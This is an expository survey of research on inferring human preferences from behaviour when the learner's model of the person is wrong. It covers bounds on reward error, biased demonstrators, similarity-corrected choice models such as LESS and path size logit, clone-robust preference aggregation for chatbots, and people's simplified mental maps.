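No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it need not. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true policy $\pi$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$:

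$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

If a person takes one of two routes 90% of the time and the model says 80%, the divergence is about 0.04.

In their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. She wants low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner assumes that she follows the logit rule. She does, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, her probability density for numbers extremely close to 1 is a billion times what the rule implies. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is about 1 when it is really about 0, which is the largest error possible.

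The two models are still very close. If the favoured interval is a trillionth wide, she picks a number inside it about three times in ten thousand, and the divergence is roughly 0.006. Hong and colleagues proved that a similar example exists for any task with continuous actions, any set of observed choices and any positive divergence, however small. In each example, the probability density of the person's actions is highest at the observed ones.

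"Likely" has a weak sense here, because the woman's density peaks at 1 but she hardly ever picks a number near it. The construction also places her quirk exactly where the data happen to fall. It proves that no guarantee can be based on the divergence alone, but it gives little reason to expect such errors in practice.

### When the error in the reward is limited

Hong and colleagues also found conditions under which the damage is bounded. First, a single reward must fit the data best if the learner has the true model of the person. Second, the log-probability of every action must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, under both the true and the assumed model. Plotted against a parameter, it then curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c > 0$. If $\theta$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, the bound is

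$$E\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, at the true reward.

Suppose the data are unlimited, and let $L(\theta')$ be the average of $-\ln \tilde\pi(a \mid s; \theta')$ over the person's choices, which the learner minimises at $\tilde\theta$. By concavity, moving from $\tilde\theta$ to the true $\theta$ raises $L$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta\rVert^2$. This rise is at most the divergence, because $L(\theta)$ exceeds the lowest value any model could reach by exactly the divergence.

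The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear is linear in the squared error. With $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.04, the reward parameters can be off by up to 0.4, and halving the divergence lowers this only to 0.28. The bound also depends heavily on $c$. In an ordinary logit model with one feature, the curvature is the variance of that feature among the options, weighted by their probabilities. If the options hardly differ in the feature, so that $c$ is 0.01, the same divergence of 0.04 allows an error of 2.8.

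Concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They derived an upper bound on the divergence for people who misjudge the effects of their actions. The bound is the error in the person's beliefs multiplied by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\beta)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the discount factor. In their grid experiments, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that multiplier is 75,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful there.

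The simulations are more encouraging. Some simulated people overestimated their control over where they went, some were short-sighted, and others were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. In each case the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from optimal play towards a model that imitated the players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. In all these experiments, however, the learner had to infer only one number. In the last one, the researchers also corrected the model in an unusually direct way, by mixing in the players' own policy.

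### A wrong discount factor

The condition that only one reward fits rules out the ambiguity in the park example. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) kept that ambiguity and asked which errors in the model are harmless. Some quite large errors are harmless for the noisily rational model. If the learner needs only to find the best policy, the model works as long as the person's most frequent action in every state is optimal, however she distributes her mistakes. Assuming the wrong amount of noise is also harmless, since it only rescales the reward.

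A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to can distort the inferred reward. In the park example, a learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 thinks that the 4.5 for going left and the later cost of 5 cancel out, so he cannot tell from his data whether to include them in the reward. Suppose the woman's true discount factor is 0.8. The later cost is then worth only 4 to her, and a reward that includes both terms wrongly favours the left path by 0.5. With 450 and 500 in place of 4.5 and 5, it favours the left path by 50. Terms of any size can cancel out under the assumed discount factor, so even a tiny error in it can have a large effect. Skalse and Abate later showed more generally, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

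These are worst cases, like the example of the woman who favors numbers near 1. A learner who prefers small rewards would not choose rewards of 450 and 500 without evidence. But he would be relying on that preference, and if it was wrong, he could not learn this from the demonstrations.

### Treating a bias as noise

Most IRL methods assume noisy rationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how this assumption affects reward inference when the person has a systematic bias. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person plans only a few steps ahead. The learner first gave every candidate reward equal probability, then updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the average of $-\ln P(\text{true reward})$,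 so lower is better.

Learning algorithms that modelled biased people as noisily rational did very badly, sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their priors. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see the larger one further away. The algorithm infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

Bayes' rule makes this worse with every step. Suppose the wrong model makes each observed step twice as probable under some false reward as under the true one. After ten steps, the odds against the true reward are 1,024 to 1. This also explains why Chan and colleagues sound so much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. Chan and colleagues used a score that heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer, and their simulated people were often far from the assumed model.

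A rough model of the person's bias was often enough. Learners given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those that modeled the person as noisily rational. Learners also did better when they modeled short-sightedness as a low discount factor, even though the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

Biased people's rewards could even be easier to infer than rational people's, if the learner knew the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four. The learner's score (lower is better) was 1.383, close to the 1.386 ($\ln 4$) of a learner who knows nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the score fell to 0.690. Noise can help for a similar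 reason. Someone who always takes the larger of two sums reveals only which she prefers, but if she sometimes takes the smaller one, how often she does so shows how much the difference matters to her. All the people in this study were simulated, and nobody knows a real driver's exact biases.

### What more demonstrations cannot fix

Collecting more data is the usual answer to uncertainty about a reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far it helps when the learner can also choose the environment in which an expert demonstrates. They measured how much reward a policy based on the inferred preferences loses in a new environment. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bound on this loss has the form

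$$\frac{d^2}{nm} + g\,B^2$$

where $d$ is roughly the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The term $g$ measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second stays the same however many there are, and only a different set of environments can reduce it.

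The result assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. If that assumption fails, for instance because the learner has assumed the wrong amount of noise, Villin and colleagues report a further error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal. Repeating the same demonstrations would not remove that error either, because she would keep making the same mistakes.

Their method first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to add the most information. In simulations with ten environments of uneven diversity, they inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when the learner cycled through all ten, and 0.14 with the two-phase method. Skipping the first phase lowered it slightly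 further, to 0.13.

In another test with 100 random mazes, the version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, so the learner could infer that she had no preference among the squares she could reach.

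## Paths around an obstacle when many options are alike

A robot that infers a person's preferences from her path has to compare that path with the others she could have taken. The result depends heavily on which alternatives the robot considers, because under the logit rule near copies of an option take probability away from everything else, as the red bus did. Bobu and colleagues argued that this is a bigger problem for paths than for buses, because some ways of carrying a cup across a room have many more close neighbours than others. If an obstacle has open floor to its right and only a narrow gap to its left, most of the possible paths go right. The Boltzmann model, as roboticists call the logit rule for trajectories, therefore predicts that people will usually go right, even if they don't care which side they take.

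### Choosing an attribute first

Bobu and colleagues built their alternative on a theory by three economists. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, treated a choice as if it had two steps. The person first picks an attribute she wants, and then picks one of the options that have it. Both steps follow Luce's formula:

$$P(o) = \sum_{x \in X_o} \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in X_O} w(y)} \cdot \frac{s(x,o)}{\sum_{o'} s(x,o')}$$

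Here $X_o$ is the set of attributes that option $o$ has, $X_O$ is the set of attributes that at least one option on the menu has, and $w(x)$ measures how desirable attribute $x$ is. The intensity $s(x,o)$ measures how strongly option $o$ has attribute $x$, and is often 1 or 0.

Suppose "bus" has a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2. With one bus and one train, the bus gets 3/5 of the choices, or 60%. If there are three buses that differ only in colour, the attribute "bus" still gets 60%, so each bus gets 20% and the train keeps its 40%. An ordinary logit model fitted to the first menu would predict that the train's share falls to 2/11, or 18%.

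Options can also overlap in part. In another of the economists' examples, one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two smaller airlines fly to one each. If only one small airline is available, the traveller chooses the large one 3/4 of the time, because he always picks it when he wants the destination that only it serves and picks it half the time when he wants the shared one. If both small airlines are available, he chooses the large one 1/2 of the time, whereas Luce's formula would predict 3/5.

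The researcher doesn't have to know the attributes in advance. Gul and colleagues define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes how often the person picks anything else. For someone who cares only about colour, a red bus and a red train could be duplicates. They proved that choices alone can reveal the attributes and their weights, but only if the menus are very varied, with several options that have a single attribute each, and few real data sets meet that condition.

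The rule also can't explain every effect of similarity. Under the rule, adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, but marketing researchers have found that adding an inferior decoy can raise it.

### From shared attributes to density

A path has features such as its length and its distance from a laptop, and these are numbers, so it isn't obvious when two paths share an attribute. Bobu and colleagues took a path's whole list of features, $\phi(\xi)$, as its only attribute, with desirability $e^{R(\phi(\xi))}$. For a finite set of paths, the rule then becomes

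$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\sum_{\bar\phi} e^{R(\bar\phi)}} \cdot \frac{1}{n(\xi)}$$

where the sum runs over the distinct lists of features and $n(\xi)$ is the number of paths with exactly the same features as $\xi$. Identical paths share the probability of a single option.

In a continuous space, two paths hardly ever have exactly the same features. Every $n(\xi)$ would be 1, which brings back the Boltzmann model. So Bobu and colleagues replaced the count with a total of similarities:

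$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{D(\xi)}, \qquad D(\xi) = \int s(\phi(\xi), \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi$$

The similarity $s$ between two paths is a bell curve in the distance $d$ between their features, proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. $D(\xi)$ is then the density of paths around $\xi$ in feature space. The model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

For example, suppose one path goes left and three go right, all equally good. If the three right paths are exact copies, each has a density of 3, while the left path has a density of 1. Each right path then gets a weight of 1/3 and the left path gets a weight of 1, so the left path gets half the choices. If each right path instead has a similarity of 0.6 to the other two, its density is 2.2 and the left path gets 42% of the choices. The Boltzmann model gives the left path 25% in both cases.

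LESS's predictions depend heavily on the width $\sigma$ of the bell curve. With a finite list of distinct paths, a tiny $\sigma$ makes each path similar only to itself, and a huge one makes all of them alike. Either way, every path has the same density, and LESS makes the same predictions as Boltzmann. Bobu and colleagues set $\sigma$ automatically to the value that gives the best density estimate for a sample of paths. (Their printed formula includes each path's similarity to itself, which would drive $\sigma$ to zero, so their implementation presumably leaves this out.) The resulting $\sigma$ depends on which paths are physically possible and uses no information about how finely people distinguish them.

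### One path on the left, three on the right

To test the model, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a grid with an obstacle in the middle. They asked them to choose a short path to the goal that avoided the obstacle. They excluded three people who failed an attention check.

People might prefer one side, so the researchers measured this in a control group. These participants saw one good path on each side, as mirror images of each other, and 47.5% went left, so the odds of left against right were about 0.9 to 1. The other 37 participants saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model assumes that the odds of the left path against each right path stay the same, so it predicts that $0.9/(0.9+3)$, or 23%, will go left. LESS treats the right paths as one option and predicts 47.5% again. The observed share was 41%.

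The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction ($p \approx 0.01$) but not from the LESS prediction ($p = 0.4$). However, this test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the Boltzmann $p$-value to about 0.08 by a standard approximation. The sample is also too small to show that LESS is accurate. The researchers' equivalence test implies only that the true share is within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction and within about 28 points of the Boltzmann prediction.

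The participants also slightly preferred the path furthest along the right edge, perhaps because it stayed away from the obstacle, whereas both models predicted that they would treat the three right paths as interchangeable. This preference suggests that they saw the paths as similar but not identical. A similarity of 0.65 between the right paths would give exactly 41%, but with so few participants, many other values fit too.

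I think the main weakness of this test is that the researchers chose the densities themselves, three for the right paths and one for the left. All four paths have the same length and avoid the obstacle. If LESS had used only those two features, it would have treated the paths as four copies of one option and predicted 23%, the same as Boltzmann. It did better because the researchers assumed that people group paths by side, which is plausible but was not inferred by the model.

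### Learning from crowded and sparse regions

A robot that uses the wrong density also draws the wrong conclusions from demonstrations. Suppose a woman can choose among ten paths past an obstacle. The paths far from it all have the same features, and so do the paths close to it. The robot initially considers two hypotheses equally likely: either she doesn't care how close she gets, or keeping her distance is worth 2 units of reward to her. She then takes one of the far paths. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the robot now assigns to the second hypothesis.

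| Paths on offer | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| Nine distant, one close | 52 | 64 |
| One distant, nine close | 82 | 64 |

In the first row, her path is in a crowded region. Even if she likes keeping her distance, eight other paths are just as good, so the Boltzmann model gives hers a probability of only 11%. The probability would be 10% if she didn't care about distance, so the robot learns almost nothing from her choice. In the second row, no other path is similar to hers, and the probability is 45% if she likes keeping her distance and 10% if she doesn't care. Bobu and colleagues describe this as under-learning from crowded regions and over-learning from sparse ones. LESS divides by the density of similar paths, so their number makes no difference.

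But whether the robot learns too little or too much under the Boltzmann model depends on how an indifferent person would choose. If she would pick one of the ten paths at random, she would keep her distance nine times out of ten in the first row anyway, so the robot should learn little from seeing her do so. If she would first choose between "close" and "distant", LESS gives the right inference.

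In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations in a small grid with two objects, using eight rewards and 150 random draws for each. On average, the robot gave the true reward a higher probability when it used the same model for inference that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. So LESS helps only if it describes how people actually behave, and the evidence that it does is the choices of those 37 people.

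With several demonstrations, Boltzmann inference can depend mostly on a few of them, whereas LESS counts every demonstration equally. Suppose nine paths are distant and one is close, and the robot is deciding whether the woman prefers distance or closeness, with the preferred kind of path worth 2 units more to her. Under Boltzmann inference, a single demonstration of the close path gives odds of 30 to 1 in favour of closeness, while five demonstrations of distant paths give only about 19 to 1 in favour of distance.

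Something similar happened in one of the simulated grids, where most demonstrations kept away from both objects but two went nearer to the bottom one. LESS left it uncertain whether the person avoids both objects or only the top one. Boltzmann inference gave almost no weight to the two exceptions, because they lay in a denser region, and assigned a high probability to the person avoiding both. Bobu and colleagues point out that this answer was correct only by luck. If the two exceptions had been in the sparse region, Boltzmann inference would have assigned an equally high probability to the wrong answer.

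### When the robot lacks the features that make paths alike

Features can affect which paths seem alike without affecting how good they are, as the side did in the online study. Bobu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the robot's model leaves out such features. They generated demonstrations with LESS as before, but added each path's average horizontal and vertical position to the features that determine similarity. The robot's model included neither of these, but its inferences were still better with LESS than with Boltzmann.

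This is only partly reassuring, because the simulated people still followed LESS and judged similarity using the features the robot had. Bobu and colleagues describe a worst case in which a missing feature makes every path look completely different to the person. She then behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts even though she follows LESS, so Boltzmann inference could be better. In the example with three paths on the right, one might pass a friend's desk, one a window and one the coffee machine. Someone who thinks of them that way has four distinct options and goes left a quarter of the time, but a robot that sees the three paths only as nearly identical curves predicts that she will go left half the time.

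They suggest that a robot can always fall back on comparing paths point by point instead of by their features. That avoids leaving anything out, but it also counts differences that nobody notices, such as a slight shift in the position of the robot's elbow. It would be better to ask users which paths they find alike, as in the cereal survey. Bobu later tried this with a robot arm.

### Twelve people and a robot arm

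In their last experiment, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task they had to keep the mug close to the table, in another away from a laptop, and in the third away from their own bodies. The robot used three features in each task: the relevant distance, one of the other two distances, and how smoothly and slowly the arm moved.

The robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, from 10 paths to 1,000, and measured how much the robot's inferences varied between samples of the same size. With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave significantly steadier inferences for samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference was not significant for 300 or 1,000. LESS was also steadier in the table task. In the body task, the two methods differed only with 1,000 paths, perhaps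 because those demonstrations were more ambiguous.

When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and Boltzmann was steadier. Their explanation, illustrated above, is that at least one of the 12 demonstrations is likely to be in a sparse region, and it dominates Boltzmann inference whichever sample the robot draws.

However, a method can be steady without being accurate, since a robot that ignored the demonstrations would always reach the same conclusion. The researchers didn't know the participants' true rewards, so they couldn't check which method was more accurate. They say the Boltzmann method might be preferable with enough varied demonstrations.

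The difference disappeared with larger samples, which suggests that LESS was partly correcting for accidents of sampling. If a small sample happens to include several paths like the demonstrated one, a robot using Boltzmann inference learns less from the demonstration, although the person's actual options haven't changed. The robot can also deal with this by approximating the Boltzmann model more accurately. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied how robots estimate the sum over alternative paths and showed that leaving it out can be disastrous.

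In their example, a person shows a robot at what angle $a$ to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to $\pi/2$ (upright). She wants the cup either horizontal, with reward $-5(a+1)$, or upright, with reward $-(\pi/2 - a)$, and the robot must infer which. If she holds it horizontally, these rewards are −5 and −1.6. A robot that compares only these two numbers assigns a 3% probability to her wanting the cup horizontal, because the upright reward is higher at every angle. If the robot also compares each reward with its values at other angles, the probability rises to 95%.

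Hoegerman and Losey proposed a sampling method that approaches the exact Boltzmann answer the longer it runs. In simulations and user studies, it inferred rewards more accurately than earlier approximations. It doesn't solve the red bus problem, because even the exact Boltzmann answer is wrong if people group similar paths together.

### Overlapping roads

Transport researchers had faced the same problem with routes that share roads, and since the 1990s they have used corrections much like LESS. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) traces one to Cascetta and colleagues in 1996 and another, path size logit, to Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire in 1999. Path size logit is still in use, for example in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026). It gives each route $i$ a path size

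$$PS_i = \sum_{a \in i} \frac{L_a}{L_i} \cdot \frac{1}{N_a}$$

where $L_a$ is the length of road segment $a$, $L_i$ is the length of the whole route, and $N_a$ is the number of routes on the menu that use the segment. Adding $\ln PS_i$ to the route's utility multiplies its weight in the logit rule by $PS_i$, just as LESS multiplies a path's weight by $1/D(\xi)$.

Suppose three 10-kilometre routes share 8 kilometres of road, and a fourth, equally good route shares no road with them. Each of the three has a path size of $0.8/3 + 0.2$, or 0.47, and the fourth has a path size of 1. The fourth route gets 42% of the travellers, compared with 25% under plain logit.

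Shared road is easier to measure than similarity in feature space, and the formula needs no $\sigma$. But two routes can share 8 kilometres and still seem very different if only one crosses a toll bridge. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) warns that the results of such corrections depend heavily on how the researcher draws up the list of routes and defines the overlap. Some versions multiply the correction by a coefficient, which a researcher can estimate from people's choices. LESS in effect fixes that coefficient at 1, and estimating it would be a simple way to measure how much similarity matters.

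*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) makes a similar correction by assuming instead that travellers dislike having many options at a junction. Letting tastes vary between people, as in the car study, is another remedy.

### People who always go the same way

The Boltzmann model also has a weakness that LESS doesn't address. If a man walks the longer way to work four days in a row, the model still predicts that he will probably take the shorter one on the fifth. It treats each day's deviation as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assumed that a person draws a whole policy, with probability

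$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the reward the policy $\pi$ earns on average and $\beta$ measures how strongly people favour better policies. The person then sticks to the policy. After seeing him take the long way four times, the model gives more weight to policies that take it, and predicts that he will do so again. In a simulated grid, the model also learned from a few moves on which side of an obstacle a walker would pass.

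Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. Their model predicted the players' moves far better than the Boltzmann model, and about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more human data. They already knew the reward, since the aim of the game is clear. They hoped their model would also help infer unknown rewards, but did not test this.

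Before the first observation, their model can still make the red bus error. If four actions are equally good and the model treats them symmetrically, it gives each a probability of 1/4, even if three of them lead to the right of the obstacle. The model learns which way a particular person goes, whereas LESS models how people in general divide between the two sides.

### Near copies among chatbot answers

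Duplicates can distort inferred preferences even when people choose between only two options at a time. Companies train chatbots partly on such comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that adding a near copy of one answer can change the rewards that the standard method infers for all the answers.

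The method fits one logit model to annotators who disagree, and it ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris. The one about art beats the one about romance 60% of the time and the one about food 65% of the time, while romance beats food 90% of the time. Romance has the highest average, at 65%, compared with 62.5% for art. If a second, nearly identical description of art is added, romance is compared with art twice and its average falls to 57%. Each art description now averages 58%, so art ranks first even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

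Procaccia and colleagues weighted each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near copies split a weight between them. They proved that this keeps the inferred rewards stable when near copies are added. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated the annotators. Adding near copies moved the top reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the rewards when the weights were used. The example was designed to show the problem, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

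Like LESS, the method needs a measure of distance, here between text embeddings. The proof assumes that annotators value two answers almost equally if their embeddings are close enough. But two descriptions of Paris that differ only in the date of the Revolution may have very close embeddings, and a reader who notices that one date is wrong will want only the correct description.

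## Mazes whose shortcuts the walker does not understand

A robot that counts similar paths correctly can still infer the wrong preferences if the person doesn't know that some of those paths exist. She can't choose a path she has never heard of, so a robot that includes it among her options will mistake her not taking it for evidence of what she wants.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for coffee in a city with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. She strongly prefers the bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice assumes the building is locked and buys her coffee at the fast-food restaurant. An observer with an accurate map sees her pass up the bakery and concludes that she likes fast food better. The researcher who watched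 the woman on the slow train made the same mistake.

### What planners leave out

People also ignore things that are in plain sight, often for good reason. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, proposed a theory of this called value-guided construal. A construal is the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. In their mazes, it is the set $c$ of obstacles that she takes into account. She finds the best plan $\pi_c$ as if the other obstacles did not exist, then has to carry it out in the real maze. The value of the construal is

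$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is what the plan earns in the real maze, at a cost of 1 per step, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles she considers. Thinking about one obstacle therefore costs as much as taking one step, which is an assumption and not a measurement.

Suppose one obstacle blocks the direct route and another stands in a far corner. Someone who considers only the first reaches the goal in 10 steps, for a value of −11. Considering both gives −12. Someone who considers neither runs into the first obstacle and needs 15 steps, for a value of −15. The theory predicts that people mostly choose the construal with only the first obstacle, with probabilities that follow a logit rule. It predicts how aware people will be of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all construals that contain it.

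In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should consider. In another experiment, participants had to remember which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some of the obstacles mattered for the plan but were far from the best route. The theory again predicted what participants remembered.

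Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remembered whatever they had looked at or walked past. One new group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and another followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The theory still improved predictions of the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. It also did so after they accounted for ten rival explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the path.

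The theory describes a good simplification without explaining how people find it. To make their predictions, the researchers had a computer solve each maze under every possible construal. Seven obstacles give 128 construals, so this takes far more work than solving the full maze once, and the researchers say people presumably do something else.

Part of the answer may be that people attend to regions of the maze instead of single obstacles. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not the obstacle mattered for the plan. Averaging the theory's predictions over obstacles within three squares of each other improved the fit in all three data sets, but in the new experiment averaging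 did not help when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side of the screen. The effect of neighbours also varied considerably between people, so two people who want the same thing may overlook different parts of the same maze.

Value-guided construal alone would not predict Alice's mistake. If she cares enough about the bakery, noticing the unlocked building is well worth the effort, and the theory says she should notice it. Her behaviour makes more sense if she has learned from experience that buildings are locked. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, allow for such habits by adding a bias $H_\lambda(c)$ to the value of each construal:

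$$P(c) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(c) + H_\lambda(c)}$$

For example, a driver from southern California may have a bias against noticing ice on the road, and one from North Dakota a bias towards noticing it.

### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Rane and colleagues turned Alice's city into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The buildings are three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Walkers can't enter the dark blue squares, but they can pass through the light blue ones, called notches. Some simulated walkers know about the notches, while others treat every block as solid.

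The standard observer knows the true map $T$, which gives the result of every step, and assumes that the walker plans with it. Rane and colleagues' joint observer also considers that she may be planning with a simpler map $\tilde T$. If $\zeta$ is her path, the joint observer computes

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde T) \prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{R,\tilde T}$ gives the probability of each step for someone who wants $R$ and believes the map is $\tilde T$.

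Suppose each observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery and the fast-food restaurant are both on the open street, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Each observer assumes that one of the two places is worth 2 units more to her than the other, so by the logit rule she picks her favourite 88% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. If she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, she thinks she can't reach the bakery in the second and third neighbourhoods, so she is certain to choose fast food there. Each observer initially considers all of their own hypotheses equally likely.

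| Hypothesis | Probability of Alice's choices | Reward-only observer concludes | Joint observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows | 0.013 | 12% | 1% |
| Prefers fast food, knows | 0.092 | 88% | 8% |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.88 | not considered | 80% |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.12 | not considered | 11% |

The reward-only observer assigns an 88% probability to Alice preferring fast food, because she went there two out of three times, while the joint observer assigns an 81% probability to her preferring the bakery.

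The joint observer needs the first neighbourhood to reach this conclusion. With only the other two, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery would be 36%, and with more such neighbourhoods it would move towards 50%. If Alice doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, she goes to the fast-food restaurant whatever she prefers, so those choices are not evidence of her preference. Even without the first neighbourhood, the joint observer does better than the reward-only observer, who would put the probability at 2% after two visits and lower it further with each additional visit.

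The conclusion also depends on how common the observer thinks such ignorance is. If the observer thinks only one person in twenty overlooks unlocked buildings, the same three choices give a 37% probability that Alice prefers the bakery.

The simulations by Rane and colleagues gave similar results. They used three mazes and four kinds of walker, who either understood notches or didn't and preferred either pink or yellow. The two observers did about equally well when the walker understood notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and she reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The joint observer inferred her preference correctly, while the reward-only observer was confident that she preferred yellow.

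### How bad can the error get?

A wrong inference matters if someone acts on it, for example by building a robot that fetches Alice fast food. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage:

$$\big|v_{\text{joint}} - v_{\text{reward-only}}\big| \le \frac{\beta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|T(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

The left side compares the true reward that the two observers' policies earn on the true map. On the right, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty and $\beta$ is the discount factor. One factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ reflects how long rewards keep counting, and the other reflects that one wrong step changes where the walker is at every later step. The last term is the largest difference between the two maps' predictions for any single step. When Alice steps towards a notch, she enters it on the true map but stays where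 she is on her own map. The probabilities of entering and of staying each differ by 1 between the maps, so the term is 2, its maximum.

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 10$, the limit is 1,800. But no policy can earn more than 100 or less than −100 in total, so the gap can never exceed 200. For a misunderstood notch, the formula is informative only if $\beta$ is below 0.5, which means the walker hardly cares about the future. Rane and colleagues conclude from the formula that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch and the size of the rewards, but it shows only that the upper limit grows. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

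The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which addresses a different problem. There, the demonstrator's environment really does differ from the learner's, as when the two drive cars that handle differently. The limit is more useful when such differences are small. If the only difference is that one car slips on one turn in a hundred, the last term is 0.02 and the limit falls to 18.

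### A hundred human judges

Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people replays of the walks and asked whether each walker preferred pink and whether she knew she could walk through notches. The table gives the percentage who inferred her preference correctly.

| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understands notches | 99 | 98 |
| Does not understand notches | 70 | 98 |

Most people got even the hardest case right, while the reward-only observer got it wrong. However, the instructions had told them that some walkers might not pay attention to notches, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The instructions also said that walkers always pick their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. A walker who visited the pink goal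 in the maze where both goals were accessible without notches must therefore have preferred pink, yet 30% of the judges got this case wrong.

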